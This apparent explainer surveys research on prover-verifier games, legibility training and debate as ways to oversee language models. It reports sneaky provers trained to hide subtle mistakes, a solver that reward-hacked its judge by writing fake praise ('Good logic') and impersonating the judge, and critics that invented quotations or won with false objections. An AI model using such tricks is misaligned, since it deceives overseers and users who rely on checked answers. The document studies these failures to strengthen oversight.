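| Both together, then problem | No | The verifier ignores the prover, and neither can improve alone |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| The four orders in which the verifier sees the problem before choosing | No | The verifier picks the right answer to that problem and learns no general rule |

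The fourth row is the least obvious. Suppose half the images contain a plus. If the prover commits to helpful messages, the verifier might learn to give "yes" a probability of 90% when there is a plus and 10% when there isn't. With natural logarithms, the prover's average loss is then (0.11 + 2.30) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.20. If the prover commits to useless messages, the verifier can only give "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the prover does better, with an average loss of 0.69.

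A verifier that chooses its rule first must account for the prover exploiting any weakness in it. If the verifier outputs yes whenever the message gives a location, the prover will send a location for every image. If it outputs yes only when there is a plus at that location, the prover can do no better than send the true location.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) later showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the guarantee for verifier-first games depends on restrictions, including that the prover always sends the same message for the same problem. Without these restrictions, an equilibrium can be unsound. But in one practical test, Anil and colleagues froze their trained verifier and optimised messages to fool it, and it remained reliable. Verifiers that had trained with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

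### Helpful and sneaky provers

Three years later, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the game with language models from the GPT-4 family. The goal was to make solutions to grade-school mathematics problems easier for people to check.

The prover was first rewarded only for right answers. It became accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways within one response, and much of its later text was unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right became slower and less accurate.

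The researchers then gave the prover two roles. In the *helpful* role, it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the *sneaky* role, it had to write wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The same model played both roles with different instructions. The main verifier was far smaller, with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of training had three steps:

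1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in both roles against that verifier.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the data for the next verifier.

Both models started each round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changed. The researchers used known correct answers to train both models.

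The most successful reward compared each solution with others that the prover had written for the same problem and role. If the verifier's score was *v* points above their average, the prover earned the following:

| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +*v* | −*v* |
| Sneaky | −*v* | +*v* |

Any solution with a below-average score earned −1, so in the helpful role a correct but unconvincing solution could earn less than a wrong one that scored slightly above average. The theory behind the game doesn't allow this, but this reward rule made training work better. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the prover's role first, but with it the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

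With the successful reward, the helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Sneaky solutions from early rounds had several obvious mistakes. Later ones often had a single subtle mistake, such as translating words into the wrong equation.

The effects carried over to people. By the end of training, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work about as well as the original model's, even though the helpful prover solved far more problems. They also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

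But the helpful prover was less accurate than the one rewarded only for right answers, at about 60% compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*.

Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

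To test the verifiers further, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers with several different rewards. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all of them after the first round, for up to 8,000 training steps. The researchers acknowledge that they have no simple way to test a verifier against every possible prover, even from the same model family.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

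Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could turn a hard-to-read solution into a clear one. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a *solver* model only to get right answers, then freeze it. A *translator* model rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, while keeping the same final answer.

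The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it must defend a wrong answer, and it receives the right one so that it can avoid giving it. If the solver is right, the reward for a faithful translation rises with the verifier's score. If the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above average loses points in proportion to its score, which discourages the translator from making the mistake convincing.

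Kim and Lee used Llama 2 7B for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 new grade-school problems.

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained by a method like that of Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so adding it barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the single prover is less clear because that prover had to write its checkable solution without reasoning privately first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain much of its lost accuracy. Letting it reason first might close part of the gap without a translator.

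The main weakness is that nobody tested whether people can check the translations better. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but a clear translation can still contain a mistake. About 43% of the translated answers are wrong, so the method is useful only if the verifier or a person rejects those answers. The models are also small and old, and the reported training lasted two rounds.

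### A fixed verifier with a proof behind it

The verifiers in all these games learn from examples. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model against a hand-written, provably sound verifier. They call a model that can convince such a verifier *Self-Proving*.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 48 and 18 it is 6. As proof, the model supplies two whole numbers, here −1 and 3, and the verifier checks three things:

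- 6 divides 48.
- 6 divides 18.
- 48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides the left side of the last equation, so no common divisor is larger than 6. If the model outputs 12, the second check fails. If it outputs 3, it cannot satisfy the equation, because any combination of 48 and 18 is a multiple of 6. The verifier therefore rejects every wrong answer, however long the prover trains.

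The hard part is teaching the model to write proofs. Amit and colleagues trained a model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not tested |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
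| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After training on accepted proofs, the model was right on nearly 99% of pairs but could prove its answer for only about 60%. A user who insisted on a proof would have rejected many right answers but accepted no wrong ones. Training reduced these unnecessary rejections and could not weaken the check.

Reward-based training needs a model that can already produce some valid proofs, because a model whose proofs always fail receives no reward to learn from. Each task also needed its own verifier and a separately trained model.

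The guarantee comes from the proof of soundness, so keeping the verifier fixed is not enough. Software tests are fixed too, yet models learn to game them. A frozen language model has the same problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a frozen model verifier can reject good answers or miss flawed arguments near the limit of its competence, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it checked answers to very hard questions.

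### Verifiers that learn what to ask

Most tasks have no hand-written verifier like the one for common divisors. For example, nobody can write a complete rule for deciding whether a program matches a description in ordinary language. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore studied verifiers that learn how to question a prover.

Developers usually train verifiers to make few mistakes on average. The *worst-case loss*, the verifier's chance of being wrong on the problem where it does worst, matters more for safety. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that if a game rewards the verifier for reducing the worst-case loss, and the verifier chooses its strategy first, the equilibria correspond to valid interactive proofs. In practice, training has to estimate the worst case from a limited set of problems, and it may not reach an equilibrium.

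The experiments tested several versions of the game on Python programs. Half the programs were correct solutions to programming problems, and half had a subtle bug that GPT-4o-mini had inserted, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and both trained for eight rounds. Two versions let the verifier ask questions over several turns, one with a single prover and one with two provers that couldn't communicate. These versions raised accuracy the most, by around 11% over a verifier that had trained alone.

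The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases where the verifier was wrong every time. Most versions had far fewer of these cases than the verifier alone, and the version with two separate provers had the fewest.

Part of the 11% gain in average accuracy may have come from the original training method, which may have held back the verifier that worked alone. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the right answer during training, the verifier working alone became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive versions changed little. The same change improved every version on the repeated-failure measure, especially debate.

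Ten runs against a prover the verifier has already encountered can't show how a new prover would do. The counts cover only these provers and programs, whereas the proof for common divisors covers every prover and every pair of numbers. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods do not guarantee safety, and that training a prover to mislead a verifier could also teach it to manipulate people.

### Debate as a training signal

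The learned verifiers all needed correct answers for training. Debate can train a model without correct answers, because a judge's verdict can serve as the reward. After Radhakrishnan's inconclusive attempt with Claude 2, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success with this method. Hammond and Adam-Day note that its debaters learned to use more quotations, and that similar training in consultancy did not help the judge.

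Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can stop a model from learning to fool its judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts supply the reward. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Its weights stayed fixed, and it had no calculator, search tool or way to run code. Alone, it solved about two thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

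The researchers compared three ways of rewarding the model:

- **Judge alone:** The judge reads the solution and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The reward is the share of votes in favour.
- **Debate:** A critic first writes an objection of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The model in training plays both roles, and the critic's reward is 1 minus the solver's.
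- **Answer checker:** Software compares the final answer with the known right answer.

Only the third method used known answers for training. In the other two, the researchers used them only to measure what was happening.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
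| Answer checker | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker, a gain of only about two points. The reported confidence in that gain is somewhat too high because the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues consider what happened later more important. Verdicts from the judge alone became steadily less related to whether the answer was right, while verdicts with debate stayed reliable for much longer.

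The solver learned to fool the judge by writing fake approval into its solutions. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. It assumed that letter 9 would be typed next after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. The solution included invented praise from the judge, such as "Good logic", and the real judge accepted it. Late in training, nearly all of the solver's responses impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

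A short program could have listed every order and exposed the mistake, but the judge could not run one. Two other changes to the judge-only method failed. The solver learned to fool the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions, and accuracy was lower when the solver had to write numbered steps.

The tricks also worked on problems the model had not trained on. A judge's rewards differed less between training problems and new ones than the answer checker's did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skill has to be adapted to each one. A few problems on which the model can fool the judge could therefore affect the model's behaviour on many others.

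### How the critic misled the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. Word limits prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will usually learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

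The researchers usually instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. It later stopped almost entirely because it earned more reward by objecting. Some of its objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Rewards also led the solver to ignore instructions to give convincing wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at nearly the usual level. The researchers describe this as a mild test, since a model with a learned habit of deceiving may be harder to correct.

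The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable and brought accuracy nearly back to its level in debate with the normal judge.

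### Tasks with no trusted check

The answer checker gave the best result, so developers should use one where they can. Debate is meant for tasks that have no such checker, such as summarising a long document or doing open-ended research. On those tasks, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. The two-point advantage therefore understates how useful a method is if its accuracy stays near its peak.

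Nobody has yet shown that the result carries over beyond mathematics, where a critic can point to a particular step and the judge can rework it. If two models disagree about whether a policy is fair, there may be no such step, and Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Even in mathematics, the judge limited what a critic could achieve. A critic trained on known answers learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but progress was slow when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict.

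Other experiments give reasons for caution. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent study on easier math problems in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false objections. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with prover-estimator debate and found misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls debate promising for training but lists judge exploitation as an open problem.

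Developers may be able to check parts of an answer even when they can't check all of it. Software could compare every quotation in an objection with the solution and penalise the critic for inventing one. This check would have caught the fabrications in the experiment with the weakened judge, but it would miss unfair objections that quote the solution accurately. Developers could also mix in problems with known answers that they never use for rewards. If the judge's verdicts on those problems get worse while the rewards it gives keep rising, the model is probably learning to fool it. Steady verdicts would be weaker evidence that the model isn't fooling the judge, because it might be doing so only on problems that nobody can check.
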